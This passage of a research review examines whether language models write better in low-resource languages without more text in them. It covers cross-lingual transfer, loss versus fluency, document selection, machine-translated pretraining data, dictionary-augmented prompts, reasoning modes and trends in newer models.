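Nearly all of these experiments used languages with billions of tokens. In *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (2024), Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues simulated a language with less text by giving a model only 250 million tokens of German. These were repeated about 20 times to fill about 5% of a 100-billion-token training run, and the rest was English. On six tests of reasoning and general knowledge, translated into German, this model did about as well as one trained on 5 billion tokens of German. With better English text, filtered for educational content, the result was equivalent to training on 10 to 15 billion tokens of German.

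English text had therefore made up for 20 to 60 times as much German text as the model was trained on, far more than ATLAS would suggest. This is probably because the tests measure knowledge of subjects such as school science. Like mathematics, such knowledge carries over from English far more easily than knowing whether a noun takes *der*, *die* or *das*.

Better English text helped with French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but not with Chinese, Japanese or Korean. A larger model didn't make up for the missing text either. With 250 million German tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters did no better than one with 1 billion, and it improved only when Seto and colleagues raised the German text to a billion tokens. They estimate that about 40 of the languages in mC4, a large web corpus, have fewer than a billion tokens.

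Foroutan and colleagues found that the choice of added language matters more as text in the smaller languages becomes scarcer. They trained models on a group of Slavic languages together with either English or Russian. The two worked equally well when the added language made up no more than half of the training text. At 60% or more, which left little text in the smaller languages, Russian gave the lower loss. Combining English and Russian worked better than using either alone.

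Another way to use transfer is to continue training a finished multilingual model on one language, as Sainz and colleagues did for Basque. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch in eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. The multilingual start was better until the model had trained on between 144 and 283 billion further tokens, depending on the language. Almost no small languages have that much text, so the multilingual start should nearly always be better for them. But the starting model had already trained on about 14 billion tokens of each language, and 50 billion of English, so its advantage came partly from text in the language itself.

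Luxembourgish should be an easy case for transfer from other languages, since it is close to German and is spoken alongside several large languages. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) treats it as a practical upper limit on what transfer can do for a low-resource language. It concludes that transfer is a good way to get started, but that lasting quality also requires work on the language itself, including better text and more reliable tests. Languages with no large relative, such as Basque or Quechua, have less to gain from transfer.

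### Lower loss is not the same as better writing

ATLAS, ShapleyLaw and the studies of adding languages all measure loss, and none includes readers' judgments of a text. Loss is an average over all tokens, including the many that any model gets right, so an error that readers would notice at once can have little effect on it. If one token in a hundred is a case ending, and a model gives the correct ending a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99, its loss rises by $\ln(0.99/0.5)/100 \approx 0.007$. This is half of the small penalty that remained in Dag and colleagues' models with 32 experts. But when the model writes, it produces a wrong ending about once every 200 tokens, or roughly once a paragraph.

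Loss predicts some test scores well. Cao and colleagues compared models trained on different mixes and found that those with lower loss in a language also did better in it on three tests of commonsense reasoning and language understanding, with an average R squared of 0.93. In all three tests, the model has to recognize the right answer rather than write one. Cao and colleagues used their law to calculate the best mix for one of the tests, HellaSwag, in five languages. The result was 95.7% English, 4% Croatian, and 0.1% each of German, French and Spanish. That would be a poor mix for producing good German prose, but it had the highest average accuracy on HellaSwag of the nine they compared, at 35.6%, against 34.3% for equal shares.

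Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, is also an unreliable guide to fluency. Researchers often use it to score generated text by measuring how predictable the text is to another model, and lower perplexity is supposed to indicate better writing. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage that merely repeated itself had one of the lowest perplexities, while well-formed sentences with a richer vocabulary scored worse.

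Text in one language can also be translated to make up for a shortage in another. *MultiSynt/MT*, the collection of machine-translated English documents, provides the most direct comparison of test scores with readers' opinions. Models trained on the translations did much better on standard tests than similar models trained on text originally written in the language. In a blind comparison of fluency, however, readers more often preferred the models trained on original text in five languages (Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish) and the translation-trained models only in Norwegian Bokmål. The samples are small, from 20 judgements for Spanish to 243 for Swedish, and the developers call the pattern preliminary.

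## Can a model write better in a language without more text in it?

Developers can try to improve a model's writing in a language without finding more text in it. They can pick better documents from the text they already have, translate text from English, supply a dictionary with each request, or let the model reason before it answers. If any of these methods improves the writing, the amount of text is not the whole explanation. Some of them raise scores considerably, but few researchers have checked whether they also improve the writing.

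### Choosing better documents

Web text ranges from encyclopedia articles to lists of product names, so a developer with a fixed number of training tokens can try to choose better text. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested this in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. For each language, they trained a small classifier to distinguish 80,000 samples of exam questions, instructions with answers and chatbot conversations from 80,000 random documents in FineWeb2, Hugging Face's web corpus. They then ranked all the documents in the corpus by how closely they resembled the 80,000 samples and kept the top 10% in Chinese, German and French. Arabic and Danish have less text, so they kept 56% of the Arabic documents and 65% of the Danish ones.

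Next they trained models with one billion parameters on up to 119 billion tokens, either from the selected documents or from the full corpus. They compared the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. In the three larger languages, models trained on selected text needed as little as 15% of the tokens to match the final scores of models trained on the full corpus.

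The saving is large, but the scores are low. In French, the model trained on selected text got 29.0% on MMLU and the other got 27.1%, when guessing would give 25%. Selection improved seven of the nine French scores, most of all on questions about a passage (from 24% to 28%). The classifier that selected the text was trained partly on MMLU questions, so it may have favored text that resembles the test. The improvement remained when the researchers removed overlapping documents, but these tests measure knowledge and comprehension, not writing.

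Gains from selection were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where the researchers had less text to discard. To keep one document in ten, a developer needs ten times as much text as the model will train on. The top 10% of FineWeb2 contains 43 million documents in German and 4 million in Danish, but almost nothing in most languages. Selection therefore helps most in the languages with the most text. Having more text may improve quality partly because it lets developers be more selective.

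A better filter can also improve a model without discarding more text. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had 15 people rate 511 English documents for educational value and translated the documents into 35 languages. They used the ratings to find language models that rated documents well, then trained a small program to imitate those models. In 13 European languages, a filter using this program kept 4.8% more tokens than FineWeb2's own rules, and models trained on the filtered text scored 4.6% higher. A stricter version kept 15.8% fewer tokens and raised scores by 7.2%.

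These percentages are relative. The score is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which was only about 4% to 10% in the Spanish models, so the gains amount to less than one percentage point. The filter also selects text only for its educational value. Training on textbook prose may help a model answer exam questions but prepare it poorly for writing dialogue or a letter to a friend.

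Penedo and colleagues adapted their processing steps to each language, which also improved models trained on the same number of tokens. Their nine test languages included Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Removing duplicates helped some of the nine much more than others, and the difference had no clear connection with how much text a language has. The tests again covered reading, knowledge and reasoning.

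### A study in which better text made no difference

Not every study has found that text quality matters. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues, 2024) compared four web corpora. Two professional linguists per language read random paragraphs in 11 European languages and judged whether each was usable running text. In the seven languages that all four corpora cover, the linguists accepted 84% of the paragraphs from MaCoCu and OSCAR, 79% from CC100 and 64% from mC4. In mC4's Maltese sample, 164 of the 200 paragraphs were not in Maltese.

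The researchers then took XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, and trained it further on each corpus in Albanian, Icelandic, Slovenian, and Croatian and Serbian combined. They ranked the resulting models on four tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and finding names. CC100 had the best average rank, 1.25, and OSCAR the worst, 3.05, although people had judged OSCAR's text to be cleaner. OSCAR was also the smallest corpus in most of these languages, but CC100 still led early in training, before corpus size could matter much.

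These results are only weak evidence that quality is irrelevant. XLM-R was originally trained on CC100, which may have given that corpus an advantage. The linguists also judged whether a paragraph was complete and in the right language, while the later filters look for informative text, so "quality" means different things in these studies. XLM-R is an older type of model that analyzes text but doesn't write it, and van Noord and colleagues say quality may matter more when a model has to generate text. Their results don't show that volume matters much either, since larger corpora gave only slightly better models.

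### Translating text from English

When a language has too little text for developers to be selective, they can make more by machine translation. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translated 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. They translated one sentence at a time and joined the sentences back into documents. They then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the translations and the English originals.

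On tests of understanding and reasoning, the model outscored the general multilingual models it was compared with in the smaller languages. It averaged 43.3% in Indonesian, Swahili and Welsh, while Qwen 3, a slightly larger model and the strongest of the others in those languages, averaged 40.4%. In the seven larger languages, including English, Qwen 3 averaged 50.4% and the model averaged 45.9%.

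The French results suggest that these scores say little about command of the language. TransWebLLM did slightly better on the French reasoning tests than CroissantLLM, a model of the same size whose developers trained it on about ten times as much French (46.6% against 45.2%). But it did much worse on tests of French itself:

| Model | French grammar (%) | French vocabulary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 67.2 | 63.0 |
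| TransWebLLM after some ordinary web text | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| CroissantLLM | 79.8 | 78.2 |

For the middle row, Wang and colleagues continued training on a mixture that contained about 40 billion tokens of ordinary web text, under 3% of the total and spread almost evenly over ten languages. The percentages imply that each test had 119 questions, so the grammar score rose by seven questions, which could be chance, and the vocabulary score by 16, which is less likely to be. The model therefore seems to have learned words from about four billion tokens of ordinary French that it had not learned from more than 100 billion tokens of translated French.

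Local knowledge improved in the same way. On an Indonesian test of everyday cause and effect, which native speakers wrote from scratch, TransWebLLM scored 48.8%. Each question has two possible answers, so this is no better than guessing. After training on the extra web text, it scored 57.6%.

The choice of translator hardly affected the reasoning scores. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in four languages using Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, as the translator. It translated longer passages and so kept more context. The resulting model averaged 46.5%, compared with 46.6% for the version that used sentence-by-sentence translation. If reasoning tests can't detect the difference between connected prose and separately translated sentences, they probably can't detect unnatural phrasing either.

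None of these tests involves free writing, but readers in the small *MultiSynt/MT* comparison mostly preferred models trained on original text, which is consistent with the French results. Translated text seems to work well for teaching a model to reason in Welsh, but less well for teaching it to write as Welsh speakers do. Counting translated and original tokens alike would therefore overstate how well a model trained on translations should write.

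### Supplying a dictionary with the request

Far more languages have a dictionary than a large collection of text. In the experiment that produced the Southeast Asian fluency ratings described earlier, Sinanta and colleagues included 300 dictionary entries with English meanings and three example texts by a native speaker in each request to the model. A tenth of the entries were common words, and the rest related to a single topic. The model could use whichever words fitted.

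The table compares this method with two simpler requests, one that gave only a topic and one that gave only examples. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of words in the output missing from the language's dictionary, and the others show the average human rating on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Language | Missing words, topic only (%) | Missing words, with dictionary (%) | Fluency, topic only | Fluency, examples only | Fluency, with dictionary |
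|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Vietnamese | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Javanese | 25.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Minangkabau | 37.0 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Acehnese | 41.3 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Hitu | 83.6 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The method itself partly explains the fall in missing words, because the researchers checked the output against the same dictionary they had used to make the model's word lists. The fluency ratings, which don't have this problem, rose by 1.3 points in Hitu, and the gap between Hitu and Indonesian shrank from 3.2 points to 1.9. The Hitu dictionary has only 1,347 entries, and one native speaker wrote all the examples, which came to 40 sentences and five paragraphs. This is almost no text compared with the amount used in pretraining.

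A rating of 3.0 is still far from fluent Hitu, and paragraphs scored lower than five-word sentences (2.8 against 3.4). The models may also have filled in the grammar from Indonesian, since it belongs to the same language family as Hitu and the five languages from Indonesia share many words. The method might work much less well for a language without a relative that has a lot of text, and the researchers don't claim that it would carry over to other scripts or to languages that build long words from many parts.

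In Vietnamese and Javanese, the dictionary made the writing worse. Ratings of Vietnamese paragraphs fell from 4.7 to 3.5. Annotators found that the dictionary offered valid but uncommon Vietnamese words and left out more familiar ones, while the dialect mismatch described earlier lowered the Javanese ratings. A model trained on a lot of Vietnamese text can already choose the words people use, and a word list can push it toward less common ones. A dictionary therefore helps more when the model has learned less of the language in pretraining, as we would expect if the amount of data matters.

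### Reasoning before answering

Some models let the user choose whether they work through a problem in writing before they answer. Comparing the same model in both modes keeps its pretraining text the same. Burkert and colleagues made 27 such comparisons, and round-trip translation was better with the written reasoning in every one, by an average of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o's score rises by 0.14 for each tenfold increase in a language's share of the crawl. On that slope, a gain of 0.05 is the difference we would expect between two languages if one had about 2.3 times as much text as the other ($10^{0.05/0.14} \approx 2.3$).

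The gain from reasoning may have little to do with writing. The sentences that lost the most meaning leave something unstated (an average score of 0.62) or depend on irony, hedging or who did what (0.63). Simple control sentences scored 0.79. A model that first works out whom "she" refers to in the English can translate the sentence more faithfully without writing better Finnish. The same model also translates back into English, so the scores can't show which step reasoning helped.

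Reasoning had a less consistent effect on judging grammar. On the hard error-detection sentences, where 0 is chance, GPT-5.4 rose from −0.16 without reasoning to 0.07 at its highest setting. Grok 4.20 fell from 0.20 to nearly zero, although its translation score rose by 0.085. The gains from reasoning therefore don't reflect a general improvement in the model's command of a language.

Sinanta and colleagues also tested models with reasoning on and off in Minangkabau, Acehnese and Hitu. With reasoning on, the proportion of words missing from the dictionary fell from 29% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 35% to 32% for GPT-5.4 Mini, but rose slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5. Human raters judged only the texts written with reasoning on, so the effect of reasoning on fluency is unknown.

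### Newer models

The largest improvement is between older and newer models. Burkert and colleagues plotted translation scores against release dates from May 2024 to June 2026. In the ten languages with the least digital text, the average rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. In the well-resourced languages, the average rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.49 to 0.34.

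Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, as Burkert and colleagues point out. If the practical ceiling is 0.92, GPT-5.5's score in Icelandic, then the well-resourced languages started 0.10 below it and gained 0.03, or 30% of the distance. The low-resource languages started 0.59 below it and gained 0.18, or 31%. By this measure, both groups made the same proportional progress, and the gap shrank mainly because the low-resource languages had more room to improve. The absolute gain still benefits a user who writes in Kinyarwanda, but it isn't evidence that developers have found a way to improve low-resource languages in particular.

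The models in the set from before May 2025 all came from OpenAI or Meta. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and others enter later, so the trend also compares different companies as well as different dates. It uses each model's best setting, and newer models are more likely to have a reasoning mode. Reasoning adds 0.05 on average in low-resource languages, so it could account for up to about a quarter of the 0.18 rise there.

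The most important unknown is the training text. By the slope for GPT-4o, a rise of 0.18 corresponds to about 19 times as much text in a language. The web probably didn't change that much in two years, but Burkert and colleagues use one crawl, from March 2026, for models of every age, so their data can't rule out a change that large. Common Crawl has added non-English addresses since October 2024, which may have raised some small languages' shares, but too late to affect the oldest models in the set.

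Developers can add training text in a language without waiting for the web to grow. They can keep documents that an older filter threw away, give small languages a larger share of the mix, or add translations. Wang and colleagues produced about 200 billion tokens of Welsh with at most 168 hours of graphics processor time. Takase and Honda's estimates showed that companies already choose very different language mixes. A newer model could easily have been trained on many times more Kinyarwanda than an older one, and few people outside the company would know.

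Other things improved at the same time. Across the 82 configurations, translation scores rose with the cost of running the model (rank correlation 0.71), probably because of both larger models and longer reasoning. Post-training has also become more elaborate, although it tends to lower accuracy on minimal pairs. A developer could separate these causes by publishing the amount of text in each language for successive versions of one model. Given the public data, either better use of the same text or a large, undisclosed increase in the amount of text could explain the rise from 0.33 to 0.51.
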